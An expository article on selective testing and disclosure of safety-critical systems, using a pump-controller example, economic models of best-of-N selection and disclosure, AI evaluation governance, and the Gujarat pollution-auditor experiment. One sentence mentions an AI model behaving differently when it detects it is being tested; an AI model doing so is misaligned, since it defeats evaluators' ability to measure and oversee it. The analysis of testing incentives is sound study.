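# Selective testing of safety-critical systems under pressure from stakeholders

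## What selective testing is and how it can be shown

Selective testing means choosing which systems to test, under which conditions, in which trials or for how long, because of the result that choice is likely to give. The practice matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people, such as aircraft, cars, medicines, industrial machinery and, more recently, the most capable AI models. Sellers rely largely on test results to persuade regulators, customers or the public that these systems are safe, and they often have a large say in the testing. Managers, investors, customers and officials may press the testers for a favourable result or just an early one, and this stakeholder pressure can change the evidence without anyone falsifying a measurement.

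### Five choices in one test programme

Suppose a firm makes an electronic controller for industrial pumps. When the pressure in a pipe passes a set limit, the controller must shut off the motor within two seconds, or the pipe may burst and injure people nearby. The firm has promised its customers delivery on 1 October. It is now July, and the test team has five decisions to make.

A firm has to choose one of its twelve prototypes to test. Eleven came off the pilot production line. The designers built the twelfth by hand, using the best pressure sensor from a tray of fifty, and the firm tests that one.

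The test configuration, meaning the exact version of a system and the settings under which engineers test it, also doesn't resemble any customer's site. The bench is in a laboratory at 20 °C, with clean water and steady mains power. Customers will mount the controller on a boiler room wall at 45 °C, pump gritty water and have occasional voltage dips.

The team runs forty trials, and in three of them the motor takes longer than two seconds to stop. After each slow trial, an engineer finds a loose cable and removes the trial from the log as invalid. Cables do come loose, but nobody inspected them after the thirty-seven successful trials, so the inspections could only remove failures from the log.

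Testing can also be selective in when it stops. The plan calls for 1,000 hours of continuous running, but at hour 600 nothing has broken and October is getting close, so the manager ends the run. If the controller had failed at hour 590, the team would have repaired it and started again. Each decision is easy to defend on its own, but together they guarantee that the programme ends on a clean run.

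Last, the firm decides which results to show. It had also sent controllers to two outside laboratories, one of which measured a slow shut-off. The file it sends to customers contains the other laboratory's report.

Holding back a report is selective disclosure, because the firm ran the tests but showed only some of the results. The other four choices are selective testing proper. An investigator may one day find the withheld report, but there are no results at 45 °C to find because nobody ran that trial. A firm can also do both, by testing ten versions of the controller's software, or one version ten times, and reporting only the best score. This is called best-of-N selection. One can use a formal model to work out how far to discount such a score.

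### Tests and demonstrations

In September the firm invites its largest customer to watch the controller stop a pump. This is a demonstration rather than a test. NASA lists test, analysis, inspection and demonstration as four methods of verification, the formal process of confirming that a system meets its specified requirements. In that usage, a demonstration gives basic confirmation that the system can do something, while a test yields detailed data. For the study of selective testing, the difference in purpose matters more than the difference in data. People run a test to find out whether a system works, but they stage a demonstration to show that it does.

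Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks. The public was uneasy about this, so on 17 July 1984 the Board crashed a train into one of the flasks at 100 miles an hour, live on television. The crash wrecked the train, but the flask stayed intact and lost very little pressure. IFLScience, a popular science site, judged that the purpose was to reassure the public and that engineers learned little they could not have learned from conventional tests.

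This was not fraudulent, and the crash provided some real evidence, since the flask might have split. Still, people who stage an event before millions of viewers will choose one they expect to go well, and the viewers learn only how one flask performed in one collision. A test team records a failure and looks for its cause, but a failure would be a disaster for the hosts of a demonstration, so they have a strong reason to settle the outcome beforehand.

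### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure can come from the schedule, as with the pump firm's launch date, or from sales, as when a large order depends on a certificate. A firm may also want to protect its reputation, or a minister may have already announced the product. The September visit adds the fear of failing in front of an audience.

These incentives are well documented in defence procurement. By 2000, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had reviewed hundreds of weapons programmes over two decades. Its *Employing Best Practices Can Shape Better Weapon System Decisions* (2000) attributes their recurring problems to built-in incentives in the military's buying process to start programmes too early, exaggerate performance and understate cost, schedule and risk. Such incentives can affect testing, but the finding is about procurement as a whole. Stakeholders may also try to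 change the rules for testing. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, by the advocacy group POGO, describes proposed legislation, much of it written by industry, that would have required the Pentagon's director of operational testing to consider cost and schedule before demanding more realistic tests. POGO opposed the change.

Commercial pressure can also encourage firms to look for faults early. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) compared commercial firms with defence programmes and found that the firms used testing to expose problems earlier. They checked a product's maturity at three levels, at fixed points in development, to prevent "late-cycle churn", the scramble to fix a serious fault discovered near the end. The pump firm has the same interest if it will have to pay for recalls, because a failed trial in July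 costs less than a burst pipe in November. So a deadline or a sales target does not by itself predict flattering tests. The danger is greatest when the person who chooses the test gains from a good result and either someone else bears the consequences of failure or the same person bears them much later.

### Selection by risk and selection by result

All testing is selective. If the pump controller has twenty on-off settings, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of them. Testing every combination at a single temperature, at one minute each, would take about two years on a bench running day and night. The international syllabus for software testers, reproduced in ASTQB's *ISTQB Foundation Level*, includes the principle that testing everything is not feasible except in trivial cases, so testers should use risk analysis, test techniques and priorities to focus their effort. Another principle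 in the syllabus is that tests can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

Two planners might have the same list of conditions and time to test only a tenth of it. One ranks the conditions by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and starts at the top, with the hot boiler room and the voltage dip. The other ranks them by the chance of a pass. Both leave nine-tenths of the list untested, and both can truthfully say they lacked time. The difference shows when somebody suspects that the system is weak under some condition, because a risk-based plan then includes more trials of that condition and a result-driven plan includes fewer.

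Risk-based testing also gives a slanted picture. A team that concentrates on the hot boiler room will see more failures than the average customer, so its raw failure rate will make the controller look worse than it is. This is acceptable if the report states the direction of the slant. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, did so in December 2026 when it reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping attackers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the institute told readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. This claim concerns the models' abilities, but the test does not show whether they would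 succeed against a defended network, because its conditions favored the attacker.

Some gaps in testing come from neither sort of plan, but from a lack of resources. In a review of American weapons testing, GAO counted 27 cases in which test resources were limited or missing. On the F/A-18 fighter, for example, radar warning receivers and defensive countermeasures equipment were not available, so testers could not measure how that equipment affected the aircraft's chances of survival. An important condition may therefore go untested because the resources to test it are lacking. But a shortage can also be convenient, and the person who sets the test budget may know which trials it rules out, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a gap was intended.

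### What would prove it

The word "because" in the definition is the hardest part to prove. An investigator can use facts about the system to show that a test result looks better than the system deserves, but showing that somebody arranged the test to get that result requires facts about that person's reasons. Facts about the system are enough for a regulator who only wants to know how far to trust the result, but not for anyone who wants to assign blame. Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they differ considerably in how directly they show motive.

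A complete record of trials lets an investigator compare the trials a firm ran with those it disclosed. If the slow shut-offs are concentrated among the undisclosed trials, the disclosed results are misleading, and the investigator can calculate by how much. In practice, a complete record requires someone to have logged each trial before knowing its result. Even a complete record leaves out trials that nobody ran, and gaps in a report can have more ordinary explanations than concealment. The GAO review found 22 cases in which test reports did not always contain the most current, complete or accurate data. In one of them, the Army's report on a rocket launcher did not adequately describe the significance of a fault in the ammunition trailer. Such an omission makes a system look better than it should, but readers cannot tell from the omission alone whether the writer intended this or failed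 to see why the fault mattered.

An investigator can also test the product in conditions that the original test left out. If the controller shuts off in 1.5 seconds at 20 °C and in four seconds at 45 °C, the laboratory result does not carry over to the boiler room. This doesn't show who chose 20 °C (perhaps the regulator did, in a standard written years ago) or whether the firm knew what would happen in the heat. The evidence of deliberate design is stronger when performance changes abruptly at the exact boundary of the official test, because ordinary engineering seldom produces such a change by chance. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test is a separate problem, because the distortion comes from the system itself rather than from anyone's choice of test.

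Internal documents are the closest thing to direct evidence of motive. An email in which a manager writes "skip the hot run, we know how that ends" shows that the manager expected a bad result and chose to avoid the test, and it was written before anyone had a reason to prepare a defence. But investigators quote the most damaging sentences from thousands of pages, and one engineer's bitter joke does not establish a firm's policy. Such documents also surface mostly after an accident or a lawsuit, so they can establish what happened at one company but provide almost no evidence of how common selective testing is.

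Sworn testimony can supply what nobody wrote down, such as a remark in a corridor or a look across a meeting table. Witnesses face penalties for lying, but they also have careers and friends to protect. Over the years, their memories may have shifted toward a more comfortable version of events, so a manager may sincerely believe that the cables were loose even if they were not. Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the witness's interests or agrees with a document the witness had not seen.

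The remaining method is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign testers to two groups, give both the same product, pay one group for accuracy and the other for a pass, and compare their findings. Because only the incentive differs, it must have caused any systematic difference in the results. No other evidence isolates the cause so well. However, the result is an average over volunteers or professionals in an artificial setting, so it cannot show that the pump firm did anything wrong. It also does not distinguish deliberate slanting from the unconscious kind, in which a tester who hopes for a pass looks harder for loose cables after a failure than after a pass.

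### Who tests and who decides

Whoever controls the testing makes the five choices, and who that is varies by field. In the simplest arrangement, a developer builds the system, a tester measures it, and a regulator or buyer decides whether it is good enough. GAO (1972) reviewed 13 weapon systems with a combined estimated cost of more than $46 billion and concluded that, for testing to be of benefit, results must reach the decision-maker when final decisions are due. If the results arrive late, incomplete or inaccurate, the decision suffers even if the measurements were good.

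In official certification, a public authority or its delegate finds that a product meets a required standard. The authority usually leaves much of the testing to the manufacturer and judges the data the manufacturer supplies. In American aviation, the regulator also lets some of the manufacturers' employees make findings on its behalf.

Under self-certification, American carmakers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval, though the regulator may check afterwards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes government crash tests in which officials run cars with dummies into walls and publish the data. These tests give buyers an independent measurement, but carmakers don't have to pass them before selling a vehicle.

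With AI models, the developer holds most of the roles. It evaluates the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. It compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which risks to test for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. It also writes the system card, the report that accompanies the model.

The US government's role in testing is unclear. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials ask developers for voluntary access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. But the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only, because in June the administration used export controls to force two models by the developer Anthropic out of public access. The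 administration had not published its testing framework when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. It has also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One would require official approval before a release, which they think would in effect formalise current practice.

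Outsiders do some of the testing. CAISI, a small centre in the US Commerce Department that has since changed its name, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and many with safeguards reduced or removed. ABC News reports that it has stopped publishing its research. Britain's institute also gets access to models before launch. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted four outside organisations as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Safety researchers complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' scope was very narrow. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration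 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

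## Models of what a selected test result is worth

A customer who reads the pump firm's test report sees a result, but usually not how the firm got it. Economists and statisticians study how far the customer should discount that result, using formal models that reduce the firm and the customer to a few probabilities and payoffs. The simplest cases need only a calculator, but even then the right discount depends on facts the report may well omit, such as the number of attempts.

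### One pass from three tries

Suppose one controller design in five is unsafe, and a test catches 80% of the unsafe designs but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 200 are unsafe, and 40 of those pass. Of the 800 safe designs, 760 pass. A customer who sees one honestly reported pass should therefore put the chance that the design is unsafe at 40 out of the 800 that pass, or 5%.

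If the firm can now test each design up to three times, stop at the first pass and report only that pass, an unsafe design fails all three tests with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. About 98 of the 200 unsafe designs therefore get a pass, as do nearly all of the 800 safe designs. The chance that a design with a reported pass is unsafe more than doubles, to 98/898, or about 11%, even though every reported pass really happened.

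| Tries allowed | Unsafe designs that get a pass | Chance that a passed design is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 8% |
| 3 | 49% | 11% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |

With enough tries everything passes, and the customer is back at the 20% risk that applied before any testing.

The 11% is an average over firms that passed at once and firms that needed more tries. A customer who could read the whole log could tell them apart. If the log shows two failures and then a pass, the chance that the design is unsafe is 93%, because a safe design fails twice in a row only 1 time in 400. After the same pass, a customer would therefore put the chance that the design is unsafe at 5% if they trust the firm, 11% if they know its retry policy, and 93% if they have seen this log.

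This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent. If the test overlooks a flaw for the same reason every time, retrying gains the firm nothing. Most real tests probably fall between these two cases. Swapping the prototype or the bench between tries makes them more independent, so the figures in the table become more accurate.

### The best of 27 scores

Many tests produce a score instead of a pass or fail. Part of any score is luck, and the standard error measures how far luck typically moves it. Meta reportedly tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a system, and luck is independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be two standard errors above the true level.

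On a test of 400 questions, the score of a version that truly gets 70% right has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The best of the 27 versions will therefore score nearly 75% on average, and the developer can publish that figure without having improved anything. The first few extra versions inflate the score most. On average, the best of two versions scores 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred only 2.51. Selection also makes significance tests misleading. If a useless change has a one in twenty chance of looking like a real improvement, there is a 75% chance that at least one of 27 useless changes will look like one.

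The correction can be smaller for two reasons. If all the versions answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score together, and the developer cannot gain from this shared luck by choosing among versions. When the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 2 standard errors to about 1.4. It falls by the same amount if the versions' differences in quality are as large as their differences due to luck, because half of the winner's lead then comes from quality. A reader who knows only that there were 27 versions can't tell which correction applies. The developer can easily remove the need for a correction by testing the winner again on fresh questions and publishing the new score, whatever it is.

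### Three hundred trials without a failure

For safety-critical systems, the evidence is often a run of trials without a failure. If a controller fails in 1% of uses, its chance of surviving 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A worse controller would be less likely to survive. So 300 clean trials put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% bound is three divided by the number of trials.

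The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose the firm ran all 300 trials in the cool laboratory, but 10% of real use happens in hot boiler rooms, where the controller might fail every time. The firm can then claim only that the overall failure rate is at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. Ten times as many laboratory trials would lower this only to about 10%. If the firm had instead drawn its original 300 trials at random from all conditions of use, the 1% bound would have applied to use as a whole, including in boiler rooms.

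Discarding trials does similar damage. The pump firm ran forty trials and struck three slow shut-offs from the log. The remaining 37 trials had no failures, so the firm can claim a failure rate below 8%, but restoring the three failures raises the bound to about 18%. The choice between these bounds depends on whether the engineer was right about the loose cables, which no formula can determine.

### When silence is bad news

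A customer may also have to judge a firm that publishes nothing. According to a well-known argument, a firm should hardly ever benefit from silence. Suppose every firm has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common. Everyone knows that each firm has tested, and a firm can withhold its score but can't fake it. If customers assumed that silent firms were average, with a score of 50, every firm above 50 would publish. The remaining silent firms would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and the silent average would fall to 12.5. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from publishing.

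Economists call this unravelling. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, credit the argument to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. If it always held, regulators would hardly need disclosure rules, since customers would treat a missing test report as a failed one. In the pass-or-fail example, 160 unsafe designs and 40 safe ones fail, so a design that fails has an 80% chance of being unsafe.

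But customers often do not know whether a silent firm has tested at all. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this uncertainty stops the unravelling, and Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) place *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* in the literature that followed him. Suppose the maker tests half of its 1,000 designs, chosen at random, and hides the failures. It publishes no result for the 500 designs it never tested, of which 100 are unsafe, or for the 100 that failed, of which 80 are unsafe. Of the 600 designs without a published result, 180 are therefore unsafe, which is 30%, compared with 20% of all designs.

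A customer willing to accept a 35% risk would buy from a silent maker, and so would buy some designs that had failed and carried an 80% risk. Customers can't tell the failed designs from the untested ones, so they rate the untested ones at 30% rather than 20%. More testing makes failed designs harder to hide, but slowly. Even when the maker tests nine designs in ten, customers rate a silent design's risk at only 59%. In the version with scores from 0 to 100, if half of the firms have tested, the unravelling stops at a score of about 41. Firms that score below that keep quiet, and customers rate every silent firm at 41.

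In Steven Shavell's (1994) model, firms choose whether to pay for a test. Customers can't see what a test would cost a particular firm, so a silent firm may have found it too expensive. The example above is generous to the maker for a similar reason, because it assumes the maker chooses designs at random. If the maker instead skips the designs it doubts, silence is a worse sign than the 30% in that example, and customers can't work out how much worse without knowing how the maker chose.

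The chance to hide a result can also affect which test a firm designs. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, models a sender (here, the firm) whose test of quality sometimes yields no evidence, and who can hide a result by pretending that this happened. When the test often yields no evidence, the sender chooses a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above or below a threshold.

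### Readers who allow for selection

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a reader would often rather have a result the firm picked than a random one, provided the reader knows about the picking. In their model, a sender privately sees *k* results and shows the best *n* of them to an evaluator. The evaluator knows both numbers and decides, for example, whether to approve a product. Di Tillio and colleagues compare this evaluator with one who sees *n* results drawn at random.

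If luck is normally distributed, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, but the evaluator knows this and subtracts the excess. The remaining error comes from the scatter of best-of-ten scores around their own average. This is only 0.59 times the scatter of a single score, because the normal curve thins out quickly at the top and the highest scores bunch together. The evaluator therefore learns more from the best of ten scores than from a single unselected score.

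The result reverses if large strokes of luck are more common. With exponentially distributed luck, which has a fatter upper tail, best-of-ten scores scatter 1.24 times as widely as single ones, and the evaluator learns less. When a single score is reported, the effect of extra tries depends on *F*, the probability that luck falls below a given value. More tries help the evaluator if −log *F* is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm bends downwards, and harm the evaluator if it is log-convex. The Gumbel distribution lies exactly on the border, so extra tries raise the best score by a known amount and leave its scatter unchanged. With normally distributed luck, an unlimited number of tries would reveal the true quality exactly.

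This does not justify hiding nine scores that already exist, because an evaluator who saw all ten could average them, and the average would have only 0.32 times the spread of a single score. Di Tillio and colleagues compare equal numbers of reported results, which is the relevant comparison when results take a lot of work to read and check. For instance, if each answer takes an hour to mark, an examiner may do well to let candidates choose which questions to answer.

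The value of a selected result also depends on how it was selected. Suppose the sender drops every result below a cutoff and shows one of those that remain. Di Tillio and colleagues call this truncation, and it harms the evaluator even when luck is normally distributed. A good product and a mediocre one both produce results above the cutoff, which makes them harder to tell apart. The pump engineer who strikes slow shut-offs from the log is much closer to truncating the results than to choosing the best of ten.

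An evaluator who doesn't expect selection does worse than one who does, but may still do better than with a random result. Suppose the true scores of good products are two standard errors above those of bad ones, and the evaluator approves anything that scores above the midpoint. With one honest score, the evaluator approves 16% of bad products and refuses 16% of good ones. If the sender secretly reports the better of two scores, the evaluator approves 29% of bad products but refuses under 3% of good ones. The two changes are equal in size, so an evaluator who minds both errors equally and thinks good and bad products are equally common is no better or worse off than with one honest score.

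Surprisingly, an unsuspecting evaluator who sets a slightly stricter standard can gain from the sender's secret second try, because it gets more good products approved than bad ones. But with 27 secret tries and the midpoint standard, 99% of bad products are approved, and the evaluator is hardly better off than with no test.

Most readers of safety reports probably fall between these cases. They suspect selection but don't know how much there was. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about the number of tries does no serious harm, but that a lot of it tends to. They leave the full answer as an open problem.

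Selection can also hurt the sender. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes a researcher who can test a treatment in one of two cities and has private information about where it works. The effect in each city is either 0 or 1, with equal chances. After the best possible outcome of an honest trial, an evaluator expects an average effect of 3/4 across the two cities. After the same outcome, the evaluator expects only 2/3 if they know that the researcher could pick the more favourable city.

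Now suppose the evaluator will approve only if the expected effect is at least 0.7. The researcher who can choose the city then has no chance of approval, though the honest one does. Both sides lose, which the 2017 paper calls a credibility crisis. The researcher would like to promise to choose at random, but once the evaluator believed the promise, the researcher would gain by breaking it. So even a self-interested firm has a reason to want someone else to choose its test conditions.

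### Who decides when to stop

Selection is possible even if every result is public, because someone has to decide when there is enough evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good, and a regulator that wants to approve only good products. Results arrive gradually, and both sides see them. The benchmark is a single statistician who bears both sides' costs and benefits and keeps testing until the evidence is good enough to approve or bad enough to reject.

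In the first case, the firm can stop testing whenever it likes and make one take-it-or-leave-it request for approval. It will stop as soon as the results are just good enough for the regulator to approve. In the earlier example, one in five designs is unsafe, and here the regulator approves a design if the risk that it is unsafe is no more than 5%. If research and delay cost the firm nothing, it wins approval for 842 of 1,000 designs, including all 800 safe ones and 42 unsafe ones. Although the firm has hidden nothing, the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting each design it approves, so it ends up no better off than if it had rejected them all.

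Henry and Ottaviani compare this with two arrangements that give the regulator more power. In one, the regulator can ask for more research each time the firm applies. It then demands more evidence than it needs, since the firm is paying, and the firm responds by abandoning doubtful products earlier. In the other, the regulator commits to a standard before research begins. It chooses a more lenient standard than it would demand case by case, to keep the firm from giving up too soon. Both the firm and the regulator are better off under this arrangement than under the first.

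They match the three arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. After 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't require more research. A 1938 law created a formal approval process, under which the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to ask for further evidence. Amendments in 1962 let the agency set standards in advance.

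If research were free and instant, advance commitment would be ideal, because the regulator would end up fully informed. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is costly or slow enough, society does better by letting the firm decide when to apply. A powerful regulator ignores the firm's costs, so too many good products never reach the market. This conclusion may not carry over to safety-critical systems. Their measure of social welfare adds the firm's payoff to the regulator's, so the people living beside the pipe count only as far as the regulator counts them. In their model, the firm also gains the same amount from approval whether its product is good or bad, which leaves out lawsuits and recalls.

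### Tests that nobody watches

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that a regulator can be worse off if it watches every test. In the model, a regulator must decide by a deadline whether to leave a product on the market, and the firm can test until then at no cost. The firm and the regulator agree about products that are certainly safe or certainly unsafe, but the firm accepts more doubt than the regulator does.

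In an example based on her equations, both sides start out 90% confident that a product is safe, and the deadline is eighteen months away. The regulator wants at least 80% confidence, while the firm would accept 20%. Testing can produce a conclusive answer at any time, at an average rate of two a year for safe products and one a year for unsafe ones, so the longer it goes on without an answer, the less likely the product is to be safe.

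The firm and the regulator are both better off if the regulator can't watch the testing. If the regulator is watching, the firm stops after about ten months without an answer, when confidence has fallen to exactly 80%, because it might lose the product if it waited any longer. By then, testing has exposed 56% of unsafe products. If the regulator can't watch, the firm has no reason to stop early, so it tests for the full eighteen months and reports only conclusive bad news, which it also wants to act on. This exposes 78% of unsafe products. Because the regulator knows how the firm behaves, it can be almost 98% confident in a product it hears nothing about.

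The result depends on a wide gap between the two standards. If the firm wanted 60% confidence instead of 20%, it would go on testing even under observation. After eighteen months without an answer, confidence would be 67%, and a regulator who knew this would withdraw the controller. A firm that could hide the inconclusive record would keep the controller on the market, so here secrecy harms the regulator. The result also depends on the firm withdrawing the controller once it knows the controller is dangerous, for reasons such as liability or reputation. If the firm would sell it regardless, the regulator has no reason to welcome hidden tests.

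Dai and colleagues analyse a mixed system, in which a firm announces one test publicly and can then run others in private. In an example based on theirs, a customer orders no controllers if the chance that they are good is below 1/3, two if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three if it is higher. The chance starts at 1/4. The firm's ideal public test exposes some of the bad products and otherwise raises the customer's estimate to exactly 1/3. The estimate reaches 1/3 in three cases out of four, so average sales are 1.5.

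But the customer knows that the firm could now run a conclusive test in private and publish only a good result, to sell three. If the firm publishes nothing more, the customer suspects that a private test may have gone badly. This suspicion lowers the customer's estimate below 1/3, and the customer no longer orders. So the firm can lose sales because it is able to run extra tests, even if it never runs any.

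The firm's problem goes away if the customer knows exactly how many extra tests are possible. If the limit is two, the firm can run two uninformative tests and publish both, which proves that it has hidden nothing. Without a known limit, published results can't prove this, because the firm might always have hidden another test. One possible outcome is then that the firm runs a fully conclusive test in public from the start, so the customer learns the truth and the firm sells an average of only 0.75 controllers. For a regulator, this suggests that registering one planned trial does less good than it seems to, unless the public can also find out how many other trials there were.

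### What the models leave out

A real customer would have to guess most of the numbers used above. In a new industry, nobody knows whether one design in five is unsafe. If it were one in two, a pass on a single test would leave a 17% chance that the design is unsafe, instead of 5%, and one pass from up to three tries would leave a 33% chance. The customer also needs to know how often the test misses a fault, and the seller may be the only one who has tried to measure this.

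The models of disclosure also assume that a firm can withhold evidence but can't distort it. The case of the loose cables fits this assumption badly, because the engineer found a reason to reclassify a result rather than forging it or simply hiding it. Most of the models treat safety as a single hidden quantity, although a controller can be safe at 20 °C and dangerous at 45 °C. They also generally assume that readers draw the right conclusions from what a firm shows them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory results on this point that broadly agree with theory.

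Each of these models treats the firm as one person with one aim, which is perhaps their largest omission. In practice, a manager may want the October launch while the engineer who runs the bench wants to try the hot boiler room. The manager may never hear about a failure, or may deliberately avoid hearing about it. Such disagreements affect what a test result is worth. In the example of the firm that tries up to three times and reports only the pass, if each hidden failure has a 30% chance of reaching the customer through an unhappy engineer, a pass with no leak carries a risk of about 9% instead of 11%. But a manager who expects leaks may also order fewer tests, much as the firm in Herresthal's model stops early when the regulator is watching.

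## Experiments on testers, auditors and readers of test reports

Economic models can show what a self-interested tester would do, but not how many real testers do it. Researchers can find out by changing testers' incentives. Such experiments are rare outside laboratories because a regulator has to run two sets of rules at once. The pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, agreed to do this in 2009.

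### Plants that chose their own auditors

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population, 19% of its manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered each plant with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent their report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

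The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. An audit team could take on at most fifteen plants a year, an audit firm had to leave a plant after three consecutive years, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the plants, the auditors and the board all considered the reports unreliable. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but the plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings.

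A plant in this market selects the tester rather than the test. It can shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor known for leniency gets more work.

### The same plants, measured twice

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 633 plants to new or old rules, then used the same criteria in both groups to drop plants that turned out not to need an audit. This left 233 plants under the new rules for two years and 240 under the old ones.

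Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

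Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare the auditor's figure with an independent one in both groups. The first row of the table covers dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The second row covers all the pollutants they compared and combines the estimates from a regression.

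| Share of readings | Old rules: auditor | Old rules: repeat | New rules: auditor | New rules: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Any pollutant within its limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat readings did not. A cluster alone wouldn't prove that anyone lied, because plants might clean up exactly as much as the law demands, or officials might have set the limit where most plants already were. In either case, though, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. Auditors under the old rules put 7% of plants over the dust limit, while the repeats put 59% over it. The repeats also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suspect this is because writing down a figure just under the limit is cheaper than measuring and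 documenting a very low one.

Advance notice of the audits probably explains little of the gap. Plants knew the date of each audit but not of the repeat, so they could run their filters properly for a day and get a low reading that the auditor reported accurately. But plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and there the gap nearly closed.

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported a pollutant as within its limit but a repeat measurement showed it was over. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Between a quarter and a third of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the most polluting plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the sample to allow for this, the estimated reduction was 19 points.

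About six months after the last audits, a survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that had cleaned up were the dirtiest ones and many of them were still over the limit afterwards.

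Accurate reports changed the behaviour of the worst polluters, and the board's records suggest this was because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, fewer than 10% of the resulting actions were closure warnings or power cuts, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping those readings lowers the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

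### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the lottery can only show that the package as a whole worked. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. For example, plants that could still choose their auditors could look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid every auditor a flat fee. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks could take the fee without doing the measurements.

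The bonus for accuracy started only in the second year. The pollution levels in auditors' reports on plants under the new rules had been drifting down, but they jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at plants under the old rules. This fits the idea that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but it was not randomly assigned among these auditors, so something else that changed at the turn of the year could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that a recent repeat visit to one of an auditor's clients made that auditor's reports on plants under the old rules more accurate.

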